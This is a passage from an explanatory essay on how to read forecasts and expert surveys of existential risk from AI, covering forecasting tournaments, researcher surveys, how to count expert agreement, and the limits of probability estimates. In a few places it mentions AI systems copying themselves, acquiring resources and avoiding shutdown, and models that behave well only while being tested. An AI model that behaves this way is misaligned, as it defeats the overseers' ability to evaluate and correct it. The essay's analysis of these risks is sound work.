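Neither question covers disempowerment, so these figures are not directly comparable with Musk's 20% or with most people's p(doom).

Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion, although the organisers had hoped they would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. This gives some reason to be suspicious of the highest estimates.

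The experts may also have been an unusual group. Only 29 of them answered the question about extinction from AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

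The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such numbers, but nobody had tested this. The figures of 0.38% and 3% are therefore better evidence that the groups disagreed than of how large the risk is.

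### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
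| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times more likely on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters', but this greatly overstates the experts' advantage. The multiplication assumes that the results are independent, and they are far from it, because the same advances in language models explain all four.

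The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts did so by more. Perhaps the experts expected faster progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

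Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecast, and may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change.

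The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was correlated with their beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader cannot use this record to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters had real skill, but there is no evidence that it extends to 2100, and they had badly underestimated AI.

### Why nobody has a record on extinction

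Every past prediction that humanity would survive another year has been correct. But people can only check these predictions if humanity survives, so the record would be the same even if the risk had been high and we had been very lucky. A perfect record of denying extinction is therefore almost no evidence of good judgment, and nobody can have a record of predicting extinction correctly.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which forecast was better. Suppose someone is equally inclined to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Those figures imply a 99.62% and a 97% chance, respectively, that AI will not have wiped out humanity by then. If it hasn't, the person's confidence in the experts' figure should fall from 50% to about 49.3%.

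In a later project with 22 people, the institute looked for nearer events that might narrow the disagreement about AI. Those worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says the best question they found that would be answered by 2030 could be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

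A reader can still check the forecasts people make about individual steps in the argument. One question in Karger's project was whether an independent evaluator would find that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought this very unlikely by 2030, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. In the original tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave 9%.

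Some of the people who warn about AI have also made forecasts of this kind. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano, who was less pessimistic about AI, gave it 8%. AI did reach that standard, so Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's or those of either group in the tournament, though even he thought it would probably not happen. In 2014 Bostrom warned that a system might behave well only while being tested. Recent models increasingly recognise tests, which is part of what he described, but it is not yet clear how often they behave well for that reason. Successes like these justify taking someone's next forecast about AI systems more seriously, but they don't establish that the systems will end humanity.

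### Two earlier alarms

Experts have predicted disaster before. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and food production grew faster than the population. New varieties of wheat and rice helped to prevent the disaster, but Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes people started, so he was wrong on his own terms.

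In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

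Nobody observed the much greater damage that would have followed if governments had done nothing. An averted disaster is hard to score because nothing terrible happens whether people removed a real danger or there was never a danger at all. If the remedy was certain to work, the quiet outcome was equally likely either way, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the warning was right. Molina and Rowland still have a good record because scientists could measure the gases, the chemical reactions and the early damage separately.

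Warnings about AI could be similarly hard to judge afterwards. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warnings will say the restrictions worked, and sceptics will say they were unnecessary. Both sides could make their forecasts easier to check by stating now what they expect with and without restrictions, including what should go wrong first.

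## Weighing the opinions of many experts

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so a listener may hope that a large group of experts will be more reliable than any one of them. Newspapers cite surveys of AI researchers in support of both sides. Some report that researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, and others that only 3% of researchers worry about one. These figures come from surveys of well over a thousand people, and they don't necessarily contradict each other.

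### What the surveys found

The best-known series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. It asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of those who answered said 5% or more. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Two other wordings, one about losing control of AI and one about the next 100 years, gave medians of 5% or 10%.

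AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the new round, reports that the median had doubled to 10%. Of the researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers were already almost two years old when AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics, so they may not describe what researchers think now. The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

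In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) describe a survey from the summer of 2024 with 4,260 usable responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of them. The largest category, malicious use, made up only 10.6%.

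In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about catastrophe to its standing panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress.

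| Who answered | When | Question | Response rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 15% | Median 5% |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% | Median 10% |
| 4,260 AI researchers | June and July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 7.6% | 3.4% named existential risk |
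| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Not given | Median 25% |
| Experts on a standing panel | May and June 2026 | How likely is AI to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100? | Not given | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Why the answers differ

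Asking researchers how likely an existential catastrophe is differs from asking what worries them most. A researcher could consistently put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% and answer the UCL question with "misinformation", just as a homeowner might think there is a 5% chance that the house will burn down one day and still worry most about the mortgage.

The UCL figure is also easy to misread because researchers named so many different worries. Existential risk came up about a third as often as the most common worry. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned people losing their agency to machines. Together, these three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, still a small minority, since the team could put one answer in several categories. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in the article *Are AI researchers concerned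 about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% "doesn't tell the full story". But the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. The survey shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but the team never asked whether they were concerned about it at all.

AI Impacts found much the same ranking when it asked researchers about their worries. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI-assisted falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio. The same researchers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 10%.

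The word "catastrophe" also causes confusion. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that usually lets people revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Humanity has recovered from much worse, so these results are less alarming than they seem next to those of the other surveys.

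The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about smaller and larger AI disasters separately. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the figure was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The 1% and 5% figures could be higher or lower than the same experts' estimates of an existential catastrophe, because the question includes disasters that leave billions of survivors but excludes disempowerment without mass death.

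A newspaper could accurately report that experts see a 10% chance of such a catastrophe this century only if it said that the figure assumes rapid AI progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The overall chance also depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the same panel, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, although one commenter thinks this misreports the question. If those figures are right, and the danger in the middle scenario falls between that in the other two, the overall chance by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%.

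### Who chooses to answer

People who think AI might end humanity are much more likely than others to attend a summit about existential risk, so the median of 25% mostly reflects the views of people who work on the problem. The organisers acknowledged this. One critic added that they had invited attendees partly for their shared ideas, and had asked them to read essays promoting some of those ideas. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

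The audience at an event about AI risk can be an even more unusual group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard with a question adapted from AI Impacts'. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median of 5% in 2023. Likely reasons include slightly different wording, two years of progress in AI, and the fact that these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

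Interviews with insiders have the same problem. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with twelve people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at no less than 10%. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers approached people through their own contacts and admit that members of safety teams were over-represented.

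A survey can also over-represent people with little interest in the question. The UCL team invited anyone who had recently written a paper in certain AI-related categories, including scientists who only apply AI in other fields. Someone who uses machine learning to classify galaxies may know a great deal about errors in images but have no reason to think about superintelligence. The team would count this person as an AI researcher, but they are hardly an expert on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

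All of the large surveys had low response rates, and AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL have disagreed about whose is better. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started its survey. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4%, counting only the people whose answers reached the final analysis. But the 15% that AI Impacts reports for its own survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. On either count, at least 85% of the people each team contacted did not take part.

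Researchers who didn't respond could change the median a great deal, but they matter much less for the claim that serious concern exists. If everyone who ignored the 2023 survey thinks the risk is zero, the true median would be zero instead of 5%. But about 1,400 published researchers, roughly 7% of everyone invited, would still have put the risk at 5% or more, which is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics.

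### Dietterich's objection to the framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required researchers to assume that somebody will build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not all researchers expect. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

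AI Impacts has answers to much of this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and half of the participants answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest. The question that produced the 5% figure was about "future AI advances" and did not assume a machine that can do everything. Another suggestion is that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny, as the Forecasting Research Institute had found that members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues that someone who means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%.

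Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people who already cared about the issue cannot have produced the result. But this also supports Dietterich, because if researchers who have barely considered a subject give the same number as everyone else, that number can hardly reflect much analysis.

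The surveys contain another sign that the researchers were guessing. In the 2024 round, they gave a median date of 2042 for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The questions are not identical, but it is hard to see why the answers should be 56 years apart.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but she defends the survey as a way to test the common claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. The results do show that AI researchers don't generally dismiss the risk, but they are poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%.

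Opinion may have changed since December 2024, when 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years and another 34% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the change in opinion could be smaller than the difference between their results.

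### Whether sceptics simply do not know the arguments

Experts may disagree partly because many AI researchers have never studied the case for an existential threat. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with 111 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety. Instrumental convergence is central to the argument, but 63% of them had never heard of it or knew only the name.

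Participants tended to fall into two groups. The first saw AI as a controllable tool, and was more likely to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that other people exaggerate the danger. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Participants who knew about safety research were more likely to hold the second view. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

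Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

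Field also ran an experiment that counts against the explanation that sceptics are merely unfamiliar with the arguments. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. The texts included a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If the explanation were right, reading an argument should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. However, a short extract may be too little to change someone's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

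The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far longer. Its project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and eleven worried specialists. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

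By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Not knowing the other side's arguments therefore explains very little of the gap between these two groups, although it may matter more among ordinary researchers.

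### What the two sides disagree about

The groups agreed on the first premise of the argument. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried participants an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

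They also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These questions correspond closely to the third, fourth and fifth premises. The disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The worried participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

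Whether AI is more like electricity or more like a new species is a judgment about which past cases resemble the present one, not a finding of computer science, and a well-read layperson can reasonably have an opinion about it. This is a reason not to treat either group's figure as a measurement. It also helps a non-expert see where their own view comes from, because most people probably favour one of the two comparisons before hearing any details.

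Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a wide split among experts is a sign of an immature science, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By contrast, practically every physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares find it worrying that AI companies can build ever more capable machines while their leading scientists disagree about how dangerous the machines are. That is a fair reason for caution, but an immature science is also a bad basis for confident predictions, including the prediction that everyone will die.

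Both groups in the adversarial collaboration also said they would learn a lot from whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030. Following well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes the number of experts who agree harder to interpret, because some of their opinions are partly copied from other people.

### How much a second expert adds

Goldman shows with the likelihood ratio why numbers can mislead. Call the experts X and Y. The chance that both of them warn about a danger is the chance that X warns, multiplied by the chance that Y agrees once X has done so. Writing this out for the case where the danger is real and the case where it is not, and dividing the first by the second, gives:

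ratio for both warnings = [P(X warns, if real) ÷ P(X warns, if not real)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if real) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if not real)]

The first bracket is the ratio for X alone. The second is what Y adds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 worrying technologies, the first scientist gave 30 correct warnings and 190 false alarms. The scientist was three times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one, so a warning raised a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to about 14%. A second scientist now comments on those 220 warnings.

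| The second scientist | Agrees with correct warnings (of 30) | Agrees with false alarms (of 190) | What the agreement adds | The listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every warning | 30 | 190 | Ratio of 1 | 14% |
| Repeats 80% of the warnings, regardless of the facts | 24 | 152 | Ratio of 1 | 14% |
| Is partly independent | 18 | 76 | Ratio of 1.5 | 19% |
| Is fully independent | 18 | 38 | Ratio of 3 | 32% |

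A pure follower adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the leader. The scientist in the second row sometimes disagrees and so looks independent, but adds no evidence either, because the disagreements have nothing to do with whether the danger is real. Another scientist adds evidence only if they are less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong than when the first is right.

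A second scientist's agreement can add evidence in two ways. The scientist may reach the conclusion separately, as when two laboratories run different experiments, or may hear the first scientist's reasons, look for mistakes and agree only after finding none. So an expert who learned the argument from someone else can still add evidence, provided that he or she would have noticed a mistake.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If 51 experts give a warning, but 50 of them would have repeated whatever the first one said, they count as a single warning, with a ratio of 3. Two other experts deny the danger for separate reasons, and each is half as likely to do so when the danger is real as when it is not. Their combined ratio is ½ × ½, or ¼. The overall ratio is 3 × ¼, or ¾, so a listener who first put the chance of danger at 5% should lower it to 3.8%.

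### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady argues against Goldman that an expert who depends on another can still add something, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of "going by the numbers".

The following case supports him. Suppose a listener knows nothing about a scientist, and then learns that twenty experienced colleagues accept whatever she says about AI. Even if they are only following her, they probably chose whom to follow with some care, so their trust is evidence that she is reliable. The listener might therefore raise the ratio for her warning from 3 to 4, which would bring the estimate from about 14% to about 17%. Raising the ratio once for each colleague would make no sense, though, because all twenty are vouching for the same person.

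Coady also discusses *information cascades*, which economists use to explain how sensible people can end up copying one another. For example, diners might arrive one at a time on a street with two restaurants. The first two have heard good things about the one on the left and go in. The third has heard that the one on the right is better, but reasonably decides that two opinions outweigh one, and goes left. Everyone after that does the same. By the end of the evening the restaurant is full, but the crowd reflects only what the first two diners had heard. The other diners' doubts would have been useful to a newcomer, but nobody can see them.

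### Open letters with many signatures

More than 300 AI scientists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It. Treating their signatures as 300 separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Suppose the first signature multiplies the odds of danger by 3, and each of the other 299 multiplies them by only 1.05. A listener who started at 5% would end up more than 99.999% sure of the danger. No list of names could justify that much confidence, and the error is to assume that each later signature adds the same amount. Once a hundred people have accepted an argument, another person with the same training is likely to accept it too, whether or not it is sound, so the multiplier for later signatures soon gets very close to 1.

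The number of names on an open letter also depends on how hard the organisers worked to collect them. A letter lists the people who signed but not those who read it and refused. A survey reports how many said no, so the AI Impacts results are better evidence of what researchers think than any open letter. The letters are more useful for showing that particular well-informed people, such as Hinton, publicly endorse a claim.

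Language models' answers add even less evidence than a signature. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and got a median answer of 10%. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include news stories about the AI Impacts survey, so the 241 answers may do little more than repeat its results.

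### Shared schools, employers and funders

Experts who have never discussed a question may still have drawn their opinions from the same source. Goldman thinks this is very common within a field, because people read the same authors and learn from the same teachers. A listener usually cannot see these influences, but can often find out where people studied, who employs them and who pays for their work.

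Open Philanthropy, which has ties to the effective altruism movement, comes up repeatedly on the worried side. It employed Carlsmith when he wrote his version of the argument, and it has been one of the funders of AI Impacts. It also paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped to choose the worried participants. A reader who came across these three sources separately might think they were unrelated.

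A common funder does not show that the money decided the results. The same collaboration produced the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, which an organisation trying to alarm people is unlikely to have wanted. AI Impacts says that it can easily find funding for such work and has little reason to please anyone. It also says that much of the money goes to the researchers who answer, so that people without strong views will take part too. But a common funder affects which questions researchers study and whom they ask, so agreement between these projects is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected projects would be.

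The sceptics' opinions are not fully independent of one another either. Superforecasters often compare forecasts, so nine who share a low estimate should not be counted as nine independent opinions. The UCL team interpreted its survey results using Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology", and cited their essay for it, so its conclusion adds less support to theirs than a survey of thousands might suggest. The survey answers are separate evidence, because the essay appeared the following year and few of the researchers surveyed could have read it. People who build products at the same company also depend on the same sales, which may make it easier for all of them to believe that the products are safe.

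The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award show why expert opinions are hard to count. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence and LeCun does not, so Yudkowsky and Soares count two to one. But the three have worked on the same methods for decades and wrote a well-known paper on deep learning together in 2015. Hinton and Bengio have also co-written warnings about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Hinton's estimate of the risk may also already include other people's views. He usually gives 10% to 20% in public, but Yudkowsky and Soares report that he puts his independent assessment above 50%. If he lowered his public figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree, anyone who averages it with theirs counts those colleagues twice.

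The AI Impacts survey provides some evidence from people who have little contact with one another, whose opinions are therefore more independent. In 2023 the median estimate was at least 5% whether researchers worked in industry or universities, and whether they took their first degrees in the United States, Europe or Asia. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than the others, although many of them probably have no connection with effective altruism or the companies in California. They may still have read the same papers and seen the same films as the other researchers.

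A listener might therefore treat the worried experts as a few overlapping groups instead of thousands of individuals. If the first group has a ratio of 3, and the second and third contribute further ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, multiplying them gives 5.4, which would raise an estimate of 5% to about 22%. The listener needs to group the sceptics in the same way. If the sceptics' groups are equally well informed and equally independent, their ratios cancel those of the worried experts, and the estimate returns to 5%.

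## Using probability estimates and deciding what to do

When Elon Musk puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%, he is expressing how strongly he believes it will happen. Risk scientists call this a subjective probability. He can't calculate it the way an insurer calculates that 2% of drivers crash each year, by counting drivers and crashes, because there are no past cases of civilisations building AI to count. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing a subjective probability with a familiar random event. Musk is roughly as confident that AI will end humanity as he would be that the next throw of a die will be a six.

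A probability also doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin with one you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side. You should give heads a 50% chance in both cases, although you know much more about the first coin. Similarly, someone could say "10%" after ten years of study or ten seconds of thought.

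### What the estimates cover

Published estimates of p(doom) run from nearly 0% to more than 99%. LeCun has put his below 0.01% and says such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts his at 99.99%.

The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. Amodei's 10% to 25% is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In the interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he includes harm done by people, organisations and countries as well as by the AI itself. Civilisation might recover from some of these disasters. Carlsmith's 5% covers only AI systems that seek power, and only until 2070. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, gives an estimate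 of 50%, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A person who agreed with Irving and thought there was a 40% chance of somebody building it would have a p(doom) of 20%.

Even one person can give several estimates. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI takes over and an 11% chance that most humans die as a result. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die from any cause within ten years of people building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time. A journalist could fairly quote any of the four as his p(doom), but the figure in headlines was 50%.

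Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* notes that AI researchers gave figures from 0% to 100% when asked an identically worded question. People also react very differently to the same number. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

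### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor say an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower than Khan's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should ignore all such figures, because nobody can justify them in any of the usual ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

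Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from an established theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, although no large one has struck in recorded history. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

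That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record helps little with rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts, scored by a standard rule, to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

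They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is not enough. This matters most for burdensome rules, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify.

Some critics go further and reject the numbers in principle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who thought a probability was valid only if there were earlier cases and a known mechanism. By that standard, nobody could have estimated the chance of the first Moon landing. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for unique events.

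Alexander's main defence of probability estimates is that words are vaguer. People are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require new laws of physics, and percentages can express that difference. He also notes that the best forecasters do well on one-off political questions, where events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody has shown that skill at forecasting politics carries over to it.

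The other reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. Suppose a smoke alarm costs $200 and a house is worth $300,000. An owner who cares only about money and doesn't buy the alarm is assuming that it would reduce the chance of losing the house by less than 1 in 1,500. A government that rejects a safety law makes a similar assumption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about existential risk. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase that risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if such forecasts are so unreliable, and suggested that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

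Their criticism still rules out any policy that depends on whether the risk is 3% or 5%, but it doesn't remove the need to judge whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million, because those risks call for very different policies.

### Separating ignorance from chance

A single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates them with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star while two are blank. You could estimate the probability of throwing a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

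Lohn calls the 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and the 4/6 its *Plausibility*. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance, in this case about the three unseen sides.

An expert on AI could give three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% claims to know everything relevant, while one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% claims to know almost nothing. Lohn calculates p(doom) from the first two numbers alone, so it is 25% for both experts.

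The method can also combine experts. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and that both are certain there will be no catastrophe in the remaining cases. Multiplying their figures gives four combinations:

| | B: catastrophe (20%) | B: no catastrophe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (15%) | 3%, they agree | 12%, they conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (85%) | 17%, they conflict | 68%, they agree |

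The conflicts add up to 29%. Yager's rule counts this 29% as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflicts and rescales the rest, so both measures become 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2%.

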